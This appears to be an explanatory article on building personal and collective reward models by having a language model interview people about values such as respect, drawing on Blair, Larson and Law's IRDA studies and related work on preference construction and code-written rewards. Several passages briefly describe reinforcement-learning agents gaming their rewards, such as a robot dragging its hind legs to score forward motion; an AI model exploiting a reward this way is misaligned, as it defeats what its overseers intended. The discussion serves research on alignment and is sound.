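# Eliciting people's values through dialogue to build personal and collective reward models

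## Why would an AI need to ask people what their values mean?

An AI needs to ask people what their values mean because people who use the same word for a value, such as respect or fairness, can have quite different conduct in mind. Preference elicitation means finding out what someone prefers by asking questions, showing examples or holding a conversation. Some AI researchers now have a language model interview a person about a value. They use that person's answers to build a reward model, which scores an AI's behaviour roughly as that person would.

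Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, describe a simulated farm on a six-by-six grid scattered with apples and garbage. Four agents each own a quarter of the grid as an orchard. The blue agent earns reward for picking apples and nothing for collecting garbage. The researchers explained this setup to 21 people and asked them whether the blue agent was behaving respectfully.

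One participant judged the agent only by whether it stayed in its own orchard. Others considered several things, including whether it cleared up garbage before picking apples. Some participants excused an intrusion if the neighbour had intruded first.

Suppose the blue agent enters a neighbour's orchard, collects the garbage there, and only then goes home to pick apples. It fails the first participant's test but passes the garbage test. Both judges understand what happened, but they have different value definitions, meaning different accounts of which behaviour counts as respect. An engineer who tells the agent to "be respectful" has not yet chosen between these definitions.

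### How a reward model learns from comparisons

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and adjusts its strategy to earn more reward. Designers traditionally wrote the formula for the reward by hand, which is hard because an agent may find behaviour that scores well but defeats the formula's purpose. A person could judge the agent's behaviour instead, but an agent can need millions or even billions of steps to learn a task, too many for anyone to watch. A reward model automates this judging by scoring pieces of behaviour, such as a chatbot's answer or a trajectory (the sequence of states and actions in one episode).

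Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, builds the reward model from people's judgements. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) call it the main strategy that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google were then using to make their language models more controllable. In the basic version, people compare two outputs for the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Engineers fit a reward model, usually a neural network, to many of these choices, then train the AI to produce outputs that score well. In some variants, people rank several outputs or rate each one. Some newer methods train the AI directly on the choices, without a separate reward model.

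Fitting scores to choices requires some assumption about how the two are related. A common one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one option to another is a logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of options A and B. If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives A about a 73% chance of being chosen. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 102 and 101 give the same prediction as 2 and 1.

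Fitting runs the formula in the other direction. The engineer has the choices and wants the rewards that make those choices most probable. With just two options, if $n_A$ judgements favour A and $n_B$ favour B, the best-fitting difference is

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{n_A}{n_B}$$

so 73 votes against 27 bring back a difference of about 1. A real reward model does this for a great many options at once, and its network has to generalise to outputs that no one has compared. The formula allows people to pick the lower-scoring option some of the time, and when a single reward function has to account for everybody's choices, the fit treats those picks as noise.

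### What pooling hides

Conitzer and colleagues point out that RLHF methods assume all human judgements reflect one true reward function, plus some noise. This is a poor assumption when a value word has several meanings, as some made-up numbers from the farm show.

Suppose ten people compare two trajectories. In A, the agent stays in its own orchard and picks apples with garbage lying around it. In B, it crosses a neighbour's boundary but clears the garbage first. Seven people define respect as keeping to one's own orchard, so they choose A. The other three care about the garbage and choose B. The reward difference that best fits these choices is ln(7/3), or about 0.85 in favour of A.

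Suppose a second group of ten people all share one definition of respect but find the case a close call, so each would choose A 70% of the time. The most likely vote is seven to three, which again gives a fitted difference of 0.85. With that vote, the reward model is the same for a group that disagrees about what respect means and a group that agrees on the meaning but is unsure about this case. If the first group had split five to five, the fitted difference would be zero, and the model would rate the two trajectories as equally respectful, though none of the ten people thinks they are.

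Collecting more of the same data doesn't help. Ten thousand people who split in the same proportion produce the same 0.85, only more precisely. Recording who made each choice would show the split, but the engineer would still have to guess the reasons for it. In the farming study, a network trained on all 21 participants' labels together predicted individual participants' answers no better than chance. Blair and colleagues suspect that many discussions of values involve different concepts "masked by shared terminology".

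Pooling people's judgements can still be useful. When people mean the same thing but sometimes make mistakes, pooling cancels out the mistakes, and on questions of fact Conitzer and colleagues expect input from a wider range of people to make the answers more accurate. But an engineer can't tell from pooled comparisons, with the names removed, whether people meant the same thing.

Writing the value down as a principle has a similar weakness. In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, and a language model applies them to produce the training feedback. If "be respectful" is on the list, the model has to apply some definition of respect when it compares two outputs, without input from the people who define it differently.

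### Serving one person and informing a group

A personal reward model is meant to reproduce one person's judgements, and it keeps that person's definition of a value separate from everyone else's. People want such models for two purposes, and a model that is good enough for one may not be good enough for the other.

The simpler use for a model of someone's values is to serve that person. A household assistant might need to know what its owner means by respect, which could be polite language or privacy. It doesn't need other people's definitions, and if the model gets something wrong, the owner will probably notice and can correct it.

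The other purpose is to inform a decision that affects a group. Someone still has to choose an aggregation rule, which is a procedure for combining several people's preferences or rewards into one collective choice or score. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, argue that separate personal models let the people in charge make this choice openly. For instance, they could decide to prioritize whoever would be worst served, whereas training on pooled data would produce some average that nobody had chosen. Mistakes are also harder to catch in group decisions, because a member whose model is wrong loses influence over the result and may never find out.

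The farm could fall under either heading. Even if the blue agent is a private tool, its owner's idea of respect may not be enough, because the agent walks into the neighbours' orchards and the neighbours presumably have views about what respecting an orchard involves.

The word "representative" can be confusing here because it has two meanings. *What are human values* (2024) describes a trial in which a language model interviewed a representative sample of 500 Americans about their values, meaning a sample that mirrors the population. A representative reward model is a collective model that gives each member of a group due weight under a stated rule, whatever that rule may be.

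### Preferences that form during the asking

The argument so far is for keeping people's judgements apart, which doesn't require conversation. One could have each person label a set of examples and fit a model to each set. The argument for talking to people draws on psychological research on preference construction, which finds that people often form preferences while being asked, instead of reporting ones they already had. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff raised this worry in the title of a 1991 article, "Value elicitation: Is there anything in there?" Blair and colleagues cite the article for the idea that deliberate reflection helps people turn latent values into concrete preferences.

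Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), in *The Construction of Preference*, brought together research on the subject from psychology, law, marketing, economics and other fields. Much of it goes back to experiments with gambles. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, a 1995 article with the same title as the later book, recounts one that he and Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Participants considered two bets, played with chips worth 25 cents each:

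- The safer bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips, and 1 chance in 12 of losing 24.
- The long shot gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips, and 10 chances in 12 of losing 5.

Each bet returns 9 chips on average. Participants first chose which one they would rather play, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each. They chose the two bets about equally often, but they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% still priced the long shot higher.

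Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the choices give a reward difference of roughly zero. If a higher price counts as a preference, the same people's prices for the same bets give a difference of about 2 in favour of the long shot. A reward model built from these participants would depend heavily on which question the researchers had used, and it isn't obvious that either question measures the true preference. Slovic's explanation is that people focus on the payoffs when naming a price, since both are amounts of money, but give more weight to the probabilities when choosing.

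In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this result. They designed their experiments around thirteen possible flaws, including the chance that people behave oddly when the experimenters are psychologists, but the reversals persisted. Other researchers eventually eliminated them in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People can therefore settle into consistent preferences under such conditions, but someone labelling an AI's behaviour normally gets no feedback and faces no penalty.

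Gambles are very different from respect, but *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2006) makes a more general claim that applies to both: nobody can know in advance what they want in every possible situation, so people have to work out specific preferences from more basic values, using whatever cues are available. That seems to describe the farm well. Hardly anyone arrives with a settled view on whether a blue square that crosses a line to pick up garbage is being respectful, so people have to apply their general idea of respect on the spot.

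### Why talk, and what the talking might do

If that is how people reach their verdicts, silent labelling has two drawbacks. First, a label leaves out the reason. Suppose the blue agent enters a neighbour's orchard while the neighbour is away, takes an apple, and has not picked up its own garbage. A participant who labels this "disrespectful" might object to any of these things. One sentence of explanation could identify which, whereas a model trained only on labels will need many more examples to work it out.

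Labelling also does little to help people work out what they think. The farming system would guess at a participant's criterion, for example that the agent should stay in its own orchard, and then mention other things the participant might consider, such as whether the agent helps with the garbage or steals apples. This is reflective dialogue, which elicits people's criteria and also asks people to explain, question and revise them. Blair and colleagues cite studies in psychology, consumer research and deliberative polling in which people who had to think through their values and reasoning developed better-defined preferences.

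Asking people to explain their values used to face a practical objection. In 2024, Conitzer and colleagues wrote that feedback should be natural to give, informative about people's values, and usable for training. Open-ended comments met the first two conditions, they wrote, but might fail the third with the methods of the time. They also expected that a language model could turn these comments into formal preference data. A verbal reward model uses the comments more directly. It is a language model that takes a person's explanations and examples in its prompt and judges new behaviour by them, with no change to its weights.

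The psychological research that supports eliciting values through conversation also makes the results harder to interpret. Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler thought the evidence suggested that asking people about their values helps produce the answers. In a comparison quoted by Slovic, they contrasted this with body temperature, which exists before anyone measures it and which people can report more or less accurately. An interview would measure preexisting values better than a list of labels would, but if asking helps produce the answers, an accurate model of them might be a model of what the interview led the person to say. Fischhoff and colleagues warn that the cues people use to build their preferences can be helpful, indifferent or manipulative, and a language model that proposes criteria for respect supplies such cues.

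A preference formed in conversation can still be useful. People change their minds for good reasons when someone mentions a consideration they had overlooked, and a view they have thought about may be a better guide than a snap reaction. But suppose a participant had never considered garbage until the system suggested it, and then judges every trajectory by it. The system may have reminded them of something they care about, or it may have given them a criterion they would not have thought of themselves. Their later labels would look the same either way. To begin to tell which happened, a researcher would need judgements from before the suggestion, or from similar people who never heard it.

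## How does a conversation become a reward model?

A language model with the conversation in its prompt serves as the reward model, so most of the design effort goes into getting the person to say useful things. Blair and colleagues call their procedure for this Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment (IRDA), which they used in the farming study.

### An earlier system that only took instructions

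IRDA builds on a simpler idea. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) had users describe once, before training, the behaviour they wanted, then used GPT-3 to assign rewards during training. *The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (2024), a review, counts this as the first use of a large language model to design rewards for reinforcement learning. One motivating case was an agent that negotiates salaries. A new hire who wants good relations with the company might ask for a "versatile" negotiator, and it isn't obvious how to write a formula for that.

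The prompt had four parts: a description of the task, the user's description or examples of the behaviour, a text account of what the agent had just done, and a question about whether this matched the user's description or examples. A small program turned GPT-3's yes or no into a 1 or a 0, and the agent learned from that number.

The explanations accounted for much of GPT-3's accuracy. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other player rejects the split. A user might want to reject any offer below 30%. GPT-3 could predict such a user's decisions well from a single example with a short explanation, but its accuracy fell by about 32 percentage points on average without the explanation. In a longer bargaining game over books, hats and balls, GPT-3 labelled 90% of negotiations correctly from three explained examples. A conventional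 classifier labelled 50% correctly from the same three examples and needed hundreds more to match GPT-3.

Most of these "users" were rules the researchers had written so that they could check the answers. They also ran a pilot with ten real people, who each chose a negotiating style, picked three sample negotiations and explained whether each one showed that style. The participants rated the resulting agents 3.72 out of 5 for fit with their style, against 1.56 for agents that learned from the same examples with the verdicts reversed. This is a weak comparison, because the second group of agents was trained to do the opposite of what participants wanted, but it suggests that what people wrote influenced the training.

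The system never asked users questions. If a user overlooked an important consideration or explained themselves badly, nothing in the procedure would reveal it. Blair and colleagues call this a "one-way street", and IRDA was their attempt to make it a dialogue.

### Choosing a few examples

Suppose a participant named Ruth types that she wants the blue agent on the farm to act respectfully. The system starts with a pool of over 1,000 trajectories, which can come from an existing dataset or from random play in the simulator. Ruth can't watch them all, so the system picks a few that differ from one another.

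To compare trajectories, the system turns each one into numbers. For every time step it fills in three six-by-six grids, which mark the positions of the agents, the apples and the garbage. A 30-step trajectory comes to 3,240 numbers. A standard method called k-means clustering then sorts the pool into $k$ groups, $C_1$ to $C_k$, so as to make this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \sum_{\tau \in C_i} \lVert \phi(\tau) - \mu_i \rVert^2$$

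Here $\phi(\tau)$ is the list of numbers for trajectory $\tau$, and $\mu_i$ is the average of the lists in group $i$. The usual algorithm starts with $k$ guesses for the averages. It assigns each trajectory to the group with the nearest average, recalculates the averages, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing.

The system takes the trajectory in each group that is closest to that group's average. It can't show Ruth the average itself, because that might have a third of an apple in one square and half an agent in another.

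Trajectories in the same group have similar positions on the grid, but the agent's conduct in them can still differ. Suppose two trajectories match except that in one the agent takes a neighbour's apple. They may differ in only a few dozen of the 3,240 numbers and end up in the same group, so Ruth might never see the theft. The dialogue partly makes up for this, because the system can mention behaviour that none of the chosen examples contain.

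### The system's guess and the user's reply

Suppose $k$ is 3. Ruth watches three short videos. After each one, the system asks her to say in one to three sentences whether the agent acts respectfully and why.

- In the first video, the agent stays in its own orchard and picks its own apples. Ruth calls this respectful because it keeps to its own land.
- In the second, it walks into a neighbour's orchard and takes an apple. Ruth calls this disrespectful because the apple belongs to someone else.
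- In the third, a neighbour wanders through the blue agent's orchard, and later the blue agent wanders through that neighbour's orchard without touching anything. Ruth calls this disrespectful because the agent has no business there.

The system sends a language model Ruth's explanations and a text version of each trajectory. The model returns a guess at the criteria behind her verdicts, plus other criteria she could consider. Here the guess might be that Ruth cares whether the agent stays in its own orchard. The other criteria might be whether the agent picks up garbage next door and whether the neighbour had intruded first.

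Ruth replies that the boundary does matter, but crossing it to clear up garbage would be fine. She hadn't noticed the neighbour's earlier visit. After thinking about it, she decides that returning a visit is fair enough, but taking apples is never acceptable.

Her verdict on the returned visit no longer fits what she just said. The system lets her explain the same three videos again, and this time she calls the returned visit respectful. Blair and colleagues call this the preference construction loop. The full algorithm repeats it until the person confirms that their view has settled, but the researchers allowed only one pass in their studies to save time.

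Ruth's reply also covers a case that she never saw, since none of the three videos showed the agent cleaning up next door.

### Asking about the doubtful cases

The system now has a first version of Ruth's reward model. It runs this model on a separate pool of trajectories and looks at the probabilities that the language model gives to "respectful" and "disrespectful" as its answer. From these it computes an uncertainty score for each trajectory:

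$$U(\tau) = 1 - |p(\text{aligned}) - p(\text{misaligned})|$$

Suppose the agent stays at home for a whole trajectory. The model gives "respectful" a probability of 0.99 and "disrespectful" 0.01, so $U = 1 - 0.98 = 0.02$. In another trajectory, a neighbour visits the blue agent's orchard, and the blue agent then enters the orchard of a different neighbour, who hasn't moved. Ruth approved of returning a visit, which isn't quite what happened here. The model gives "respectful" 0.55 and "disrespectful" 0.45, so $U = 1 - 0.10 = 0.90$. Whenever the two probabilities add up to 1, $U$ is twice the smaller one.

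The system shows Ruth the trajectory with the highest $U$ and asks her to explain it. She says the agent was disrespectful, because that neighbour had done nothing to it. The system adds the trajectory and her explanation to the prompt, scores the pool again, and asks about the trajectory that now has the highest $U$. It stops when every $U$ in the pool is below a threshold, $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, the system stops only when the model gives one answer a probability above 90% for every trajectory. The farming study also allowed one pass of this loop, and the finished models used four explained examples per participant.

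The model can be wrong even when $U$ is low. If it has misread Ruth and gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.99, the system won't ask her. The prompt also encourages the model to reason in writing before it answers, which may distort the score. Once the model has written an argument for "disrespectful", that word is very likely to follow, even if another attempt would have produced the opposite argument.

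### What the finished model reads

When the questions stop, Ruth's verbal reward model consists of a language model and a prompt with six parts:

1. a description of the farm and a key to the symbols
2. the dialogue, including Ruth's explanations, the system's guesses and her replies
3. a statement that the goal is to predict whether behaviour fits Ruth's definition
4. the new trajectory, written as text
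5. encouragement to reason step by step
6. instructions on the format of the answer, so that a program can read it

Only the trajectory changes from one use to the next. In the text version, M is the main (blue) agent, B is another agent, A is an apple, G is garbage and a dot is an empty square. One step might look roughly like this, with the blue agent crossing out of its own orchard in the top left:

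```
Step 11: Main agent moved from [1, 2] to [1, 3].
A . . | . . G
. . . | M . .
. G . | . . B
- - - - - - -
. A . | . . .
. . . | A . .
B . . | . B .
```

A program can write all of this from the simulator's records, so nobody has to describe the trajectories by hand. Blair and colleagues used text because the image-reading models they tried did badly on the spatial detail of grid worlds. According to their 2024 preprint, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the guesses, but according to the 2025 conference paper, the system used GPT-3.5. Both models are now several generations old, and the researchers expected the procedure to work better as models improved.

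The reward is 1 if "respectful" is the more probable answer and 0 otherwise. A trajectory with a 0.55 probability of "respectful" therefore earns the same reward as one with 0.99, and an agent can't learn to prefer a clearly respectful trajectory to a borderline one. Kwon and colleagues listed binary rewards as a limitation of their system and planned to try the model's probabilities instead.

Reading the whole trajectory lets the model apply criteria about the order of events. In standard reinforcement learning, the reward depends only on the current state and action, which on the farm means the present contents of the grid and the agent's next move. Ruth's rule about returned visits also depends on what happened earlier. If the neighbour walks through the blue agent's orchard at step 4 and goes home, Ruth approves of the blue agent walking through the neighbour's orchard at step 11. She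 objects if the blue agent goes first, even though the grid can look the same in both cases when the blue agent crosses the boundary.

Several of the 12 criteria that Blair and colleagues found in participants' conversations involve time, including how long the agent spends in other orchards and whether it picks up garbage before apples. A reward based on the current state could handle part of the garbage rule by penalising the agent for taking an apple while garbage remains. But once the garbage is gone, the grid doesn't show who removed it.

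### From labels to a trained agent

Blair and colleagues compared their reward models with people's verdicts but didn't train an agent. They cite Kwon and colleagues' finding that an agent's accuracy mirrors the accuracy of its reward labels, and infer that results about reward models carry over to trained agents.

That finding comes from the Ultimatum Game, where each episode is a single decision. Label accuracy and agent performance are less closely linked in the paper's other experiments. In simple two-player games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-3's labels were right 61% of the time on average but the agents were right 88% of the time, because an agent needs to learn only one correct outcome. With the "versatile" bargaining style, the conventional classifier labelled about as accurately as GPT-3, but the agent it trained did much worse than GPT-3's. The classifier answered "no" 96%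 of the time, so its agent almost never earned a reward and had little to learn from.

A reward model can also score well on accuracy despite a serious mistake. If Ruth's model wrongly approves of some odd behaviour that rarely appears in the test examples, its score will barely drop, but an agent trained with it may find that behaviour and repeat it.

### Writing the reward as code

A language model can also write a program that computes the reward. *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes this from using the model to give the rewards directly. Once the program exists, training no longer needs the language model to judge each episode. A program for Ruth's definition of respect might look like this:

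```python
def respectful(trajectory):
    visitors = set()
    for step in trajectory:
        visitors.update(step.neighbours_in_blue_orchard)
        owner = step.orchard_owner  # whose orchard the blue agent is in
        if owner != "blue":
            if step.took_apple:
                return 0
            if owner not in visitors and not step.took_garbage:
                return 0
    return 1
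```

This looks reasonable but contains a mistake. Ruth allows the agent to cross the boundary to clear up garbage, but if the garbage is two squares past it, the agent scores 0 on its first step across, before it can reach the garbage.

In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) found a comparable mistake in code that GPT-4o wrote for a simulated kitchen. The instructions were for the agent to avoid a stool while going to pick up or deliver an egg. The code applied the stool penalty only when the agent picked up or put down the egg, so the agent didn't avoid the stool. The reward function received only the state and action, from which it is hard to tell what errand the agent is on.

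Their solution divides a task into subtasks, such as picking up an egg, and has the language model write two reward functions. The low-level function takes the current subtask as input and scores how well the agent carries it out. The high-level function scores the choice of the next subtask and also takes the previous subtask as input.

They prove that this can express instructions that an ordinary reward function can't. Suppose the agent should do B after A and D after C, but A and C leave the world in the same state. A function of state and action must give B the same reward whether A or C came before it. A function that also receives the previous subtask can reward B only when it follows A.

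In a simulated rescue task, the instruction was to deliver all supplies of one type before switching to another. Qian and colleagues considered only the generated rewards that still let the agent finish its task. With two-level rewards, 77% of agents followed the instruction perfectly, compared with 12.5% with ordinary rewards, a result they attributed to coincidence. Fifteen people who watched videos rated how well the agents followed the instruction, giving those with two-level rewards 4.76 out of 5 and those with ordinary rewards 2.42. The two-level format also helped in a salad-making task with a preferred chopping order, even though ordinary rewards could in principle express that order. With two-level rewards, 93% of agents matched the order, compared with 10% with ordinary rewards.

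These raters compared behaviour with instructions the researchers had supplied, so the study tests how well a language model translates a clear specification, whereas much of IRDA's work is helping someone arrive at one. Knowing the previous subtask also wouldn't always be enough to apply Ruth's rule, which depends on visits that could have happened at any earlier point. The proof doesn't rule out code that handles this, and the program above does so by checking the whole trajectory. But whoever writes such a program has to know that earlier visits matter.

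Reward code can also run as written and still miss what the user wanted. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a four-legged robot that is told to trot. It may learn to pull itself along with its front legs and drag its hind legs, because this earns a high reward for forward motion. In ROOT's system, a video-reading model describes what is wrong with the trained robot's behavior, and language models then revise the code. Human evaluators preferred the results to those of other code-writing methods in 51 to 63% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no preference.

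### Cost, flexibility and checking

The main argument for code is that it is cheaper to run. Sadikoglu and colleagues train on at least 20 million simulation steps for each version of the reward. A small farm would probably need fewer, but 20 million steps in 30-step episodes would require about 670,000 calls to Ruth's verbal reward model. If each prompt contained 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the language model would have to read about two billion tokens to train one agent on one person's idea of one value. Blair and colleagues acknowledge that this can become prohibitively expensive. In the Ultimatum Game, Kwon and colleagues avoided the problem by reusing GPT-3's judgments of 50 proposals, which works only when there are few outcomes to judge.

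Code takes almost no compute to run, but finding good code can take a lot. Qian and colleagues generated eight candidates at a time and trained an agent on each one that passed basic checks. The checks covered whether the code compiled and used permitted variables, and later whether the agent still completed its task, but not whether the agent followed the person's instruction. Blair and colleagues mention a compromise, which is to use the verbal model to train a reward model that needs little compute for each judgement, though the new model would probably copy the verbal model's mistakes.

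The verbal model is more flexible than the program when something unexpected happens. Suppose the blue agent blocks a neighbour's path by standing at the edge of its own orchard. Ruth never mentioned blocking, so the program returns 1. The verbal model can infer from her other remarks that she would object, and it may well be right. But it may instead be relying on a general idea of respect from its training data, and the 0 or 1 it returns doesn't show which basis it used.

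A programmer can check code more easily, because they can find the garbage mistake by reading a few lines and fix it. Ruth may not be able to do that, and Blair and colleagues designed IRDA for people with no technical knowledge. She can reread her conversation and correct anything she said badly, but she can't tell from it how her remarks will affect the model's verdict in a new case. The model's written reasoning offers some clues, though it may not accurately describe what produced the answer. Her reward model also depends on the underlying language model. If the provider replaces that model, the same conversation could produce different verdicts, and Ruth might not find out until the agent did something she disliked.

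## How well did reflective dialogue work when it was tested?

Reflective dialogue produced more accurate reward models in both of Blair and colleagues' studies, but the models still made many mistakes. In the farming study, models built from the full IRDA conversation scored 68%, compared with 59% for models built without the reflective part and 50% expected from guessing. In the self-driving car study, the scores were 65% with the reflective part and 53% without it, and small neural networks trained on 30 labels from each person did better than both.

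### What the participants did

All 30 participants, 21 in the farming study and nine in the car study, came from the University of Waterloo in Canada and were 18 to 39 years old. More than half of the farming participants said they were unfamiliar with reinforcement learning, so they were a reasonable match for IRDA's intended users.

Each session began with about five minutes of explanation. The researchers described the simulated world in detail so that any disagreement would come from people's opinions, not from different assumptions about the rules. The IRDA dialogue came next and took an average of 16 minutes in the farming study and 18.5 in the car study, though the slowest people took over half an hour. Participants then labelled 50 scenarios, which were the same for everyone in that study, and gave a ten-minute interview.

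The car study used the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. Participants said whether the car should stay on course or swerve. Either choice would harm someone. In one scenario, the car would hit four girls and a female doctor crossing against a red signal if it stayed on course, or four boys and a male doctor crossing on green if it swerved.

The researchers used 30 of each person's labels to train neural networks for comparison, and tested the reward models on the other 20.

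### Accuracy with and without reflection

In the farming study, one label was much more common than the other, which makes ordinary accuracy misleading. If Ruth called 16 of the 20 test trajectories disrespectful, a model that always predicted "disrespectful" would be right 80% of the time without having learned anything about her. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by calculating accuracy separately for each label and averaging the two. The same model would get 100% on the disrespectful trajectories and 0% on the respectful ones, so its balanced accuracy would be 50%. The car study used ordinary accuracy.

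The results were as follows, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets where Blair and colleagues give them:

| Method | Learned from | Farming (balanced accuracy) | Cars (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal reward model with reflection (IRDA) | 4 explained examples (farming) or 6 (cars), plus the reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Verbal reward model without reflection | Explained examples only | 59% | 53% |
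| Neural network for each person | 30 labels from that person | 59% (53–65%) | 79% (74–84%) |
| Pooled neural network | 30 labels from every person | 48% (46–50%) | 77% (75–78%) |
| Image-reading network for each person | 30 labels from that person | not tested | 67% (61–73%) |
| Pooled image-reading network | 30 labels from every person | not tested | 77% (70–83%) |

In the farming study, adding reflection raised the models' accuracy by 9 percentage points (confidence interval 5 to 13 points, p = .002). A gain this consistent would be very unlikely if models with and without reflection were equally accurate.

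The evidence from the car study is weaker. The average gain was 12 points, or between two and three more correct answers out of 20, but the interval runs from 4 to 27 points and the p-value is .05. The interval extends much further above the average than below it, which suggests that one or two of the nine participants gained far more than the others. Blair and colleagues called the difference significant in their preprint, but their conference paper reports the same numbers without describing it that way.

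### Comparison with neural networks

In the farming study, a network trained on 30 of a person's labels scored 59%, the same as the verbal model without reflection, which had only a few explained examples. This is a good result for explanations, with or without reflection, but the network was a weak baseline. Its single layer of 32 neurons took 3,240 numbers per trajectory as input, so it had over 100,000 weights to fit from 30 labels.

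The networks had a much easier task in the car study. Each scenario was represented by 26 numbers describing things like how many people each choice would harm, who they were and whether they were crossing legally. Eight of the nine participants said they considered the number of casualties, and eight considered the traffic rules, so the input already contained many of the relevant criteria. The network scored 79%, against 65% for IRDA. Pooling helps when people mostly agree and each example is hard to learn from. When the input was images of the scenarios instead, the individual networks fell to 67% while the pooled one stayed at 77%.

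Blair and colleagues write in a figure caption in the preprint that IRDA "consistently outperforms other approaches" in the car study, although they report in the text that the networks did better. The claim might hold for networks trained on only six labels, but it's wrong for networks trained on 30. The conference version no longer includes the sentence.

Blair and colleagues describe IRDA as more sample-efficient than supervised learning, which is true if a sample means an example that the person looks at. It's less clear that IRDA saves the person any time. Participants in the car study took about 14 seconds per label, so 30 labels would take around seven minutes, while the dialogue took 18 and a half. In the farming study, 30 labels would take about eight minutes and the dialogue took 16. These figures probably understate labelling time somewhat, because participants had just spent a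 quarter of an hour thinking about the subject. Even so, someone who wanted a model of a person's views on the car dilemmas would have done better to ask for labels.

### Twelve criteria for respect

To find out what participants meant by respect, the researchers read through the farming conversations and listed every criterion that people used. They found 12, which fall roughly into four groups:

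- **Boundaries:** whether the agent stays in its own orchard, how long it spends in other orchards, and whether it enters one while the owner is away.
- **Treatment of the neighbours:** whether it takes their apples, whether it gets in their way (by blocking, following or crowding them), and whether they had done the same thing to it first.
- **Garbage:** whether it picks up its own, whether it picks up other people's, and whether it does so before picking apples.
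- **Work:** whether it finishes what the participant thought its task was, whether it eats the apples in its own orchard, and whether it moves efficiently instead of wandering about.

The most common criterion was whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, but it was often not the one that mattered most to the people who used it. One participant used a single criterion and three used seven. Many ranked their criteria or made one depend on another. For example, a participant named Ruth allowed the agent to cross a boundary for garbage but not for apples.

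The criteria about work are a little surprising, because an agent that wanders around its own orchard without picking anything is inefficient but not obviously disrespectful to anyone. Some participants may have been judging whether the agent behaved well in general. If so, their labels measure something broader than respect, and so does a reward model that predicts those labels accurately.

### How much people disagreed

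The researchers measured overlap between people's criteria with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of criteria two people share divided by the number either of them uses. If Ruth considers boundaries, stolen apples, returned visits and garbage next door, and another participant considers boundaries and the agent's own garbage, they share one criterion out of five, so their similarity is 0.2. In the farming study, the average across all pairs was 0.357, about what two people would score if they each used four criteria and shared two. Only one of the 210 pairs used the same set of criteria.

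In the car study, the average was 0.464. Part of that difference may come from the method, because the car participants drew on nine criteria instead of 12, and a shorter list makes overlap more likely. Jaccard similarity also falls when one person mentions more criteria than another. The participant with one criterion could score at most 0.14 against someone with seven, even if both cared most about the same thing.

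People with different criteria can still reach the same verdict. An agent that stays at home, clears its garbage and then picks its apples passes nearly every test on the list. To measure agreement on verdicts, the researchers used Fleiss' kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is how often two participants give a scenario the same label, on average, and $P_e$ is how often they would do so by chance, given how common each label is. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.336 for the farm and 0.460 for the cars. If both labels were equally common, chance would produce 50% agreement, so these values would mean two people agree on about 67% of the farming trajectories and 73% of the car dilemmas.

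People disagreed a fair amount about respect and somewhat less about the cars. Kappa can't show why. Some of the disagreement might come from carelessness or changes of mind, and separating that out would require people to label the same scenarios twice. The criteria are better evidence that people had different definitions, since they come from what participants said.

### Did the models learn about the individual?

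Kappa also provides a yardstick that Blair and colleagues did not report. Suppose someone predicted Ruth's labels by copying those of another participant, chosen at random for each trajectory. The expected balanced accuracy is

$$\frac{1 + \kappa}{2}$$

however uneven the labels are. In the farming study this comes to about 67%, against IRDA's 68%. In the car study, copying would achieve an ordinary accuracy of at least 73%, against IRDA's 65%. These figures are approximate, because the kappas cover all 50 scenarios and the accuracy scores cover only 20. (The preprint also gives the farming kappa as 0.23 in one place, which would put copying at 62%, but 0.336 is the figure everywhere else.)

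Sixteen minutes of conversation with Ruth therefore produced a model that predicted her answers about as well as copying a random fellow participant's answers would have, and in the car study the models did worse than copying. Unlike copying, a verbal reward model can judge scenarios that nobody has judged yet. But a personal model is meant to capture something particular to Ruth, and a score of 68% doesn't show that it does.

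A direct test would be to run Ruth's model on everyone else's labels. If it predicted their answers as accurately as hers, it would have learned a common idea of respect and little about her. Another useful test would be to score the language model with no information about the participant. Both tests could use data the researchers already have.

Differences in how people interpret respect can't fully explain the pooled network's score of 48%. Blair and colleagues take its failure as evidence of those differences, because the network had 21 times as much data as the individual ones. But if copying one random person scores 67%, as calculated above, then giving all participants the same well-chosen verdict on each trajectory would score at least that much, so the network also failed to learn what people agreed on.

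One likely reason is that the extra labels covered few new trajectories. Everyone labelled the same 50, so the pooled network's 630 labels covered at most 50 different trajectories. A network that has to learn what an intrusion looks like from raw grid positions needs more trajectories, and extra opinions about the same ones don't help much. The participants' varied criteria are better evidence that they disagreed about respect than the network's score is.

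### Did reflection cause the gain?

The comparison between 68% and 59% is supposed to isolate the effect of reflection. Each participant had only one conversation, with the full IRDA system. The researchers made the baseline by leaving part of that conversation out of the prompt, and their two papers differ on which part.

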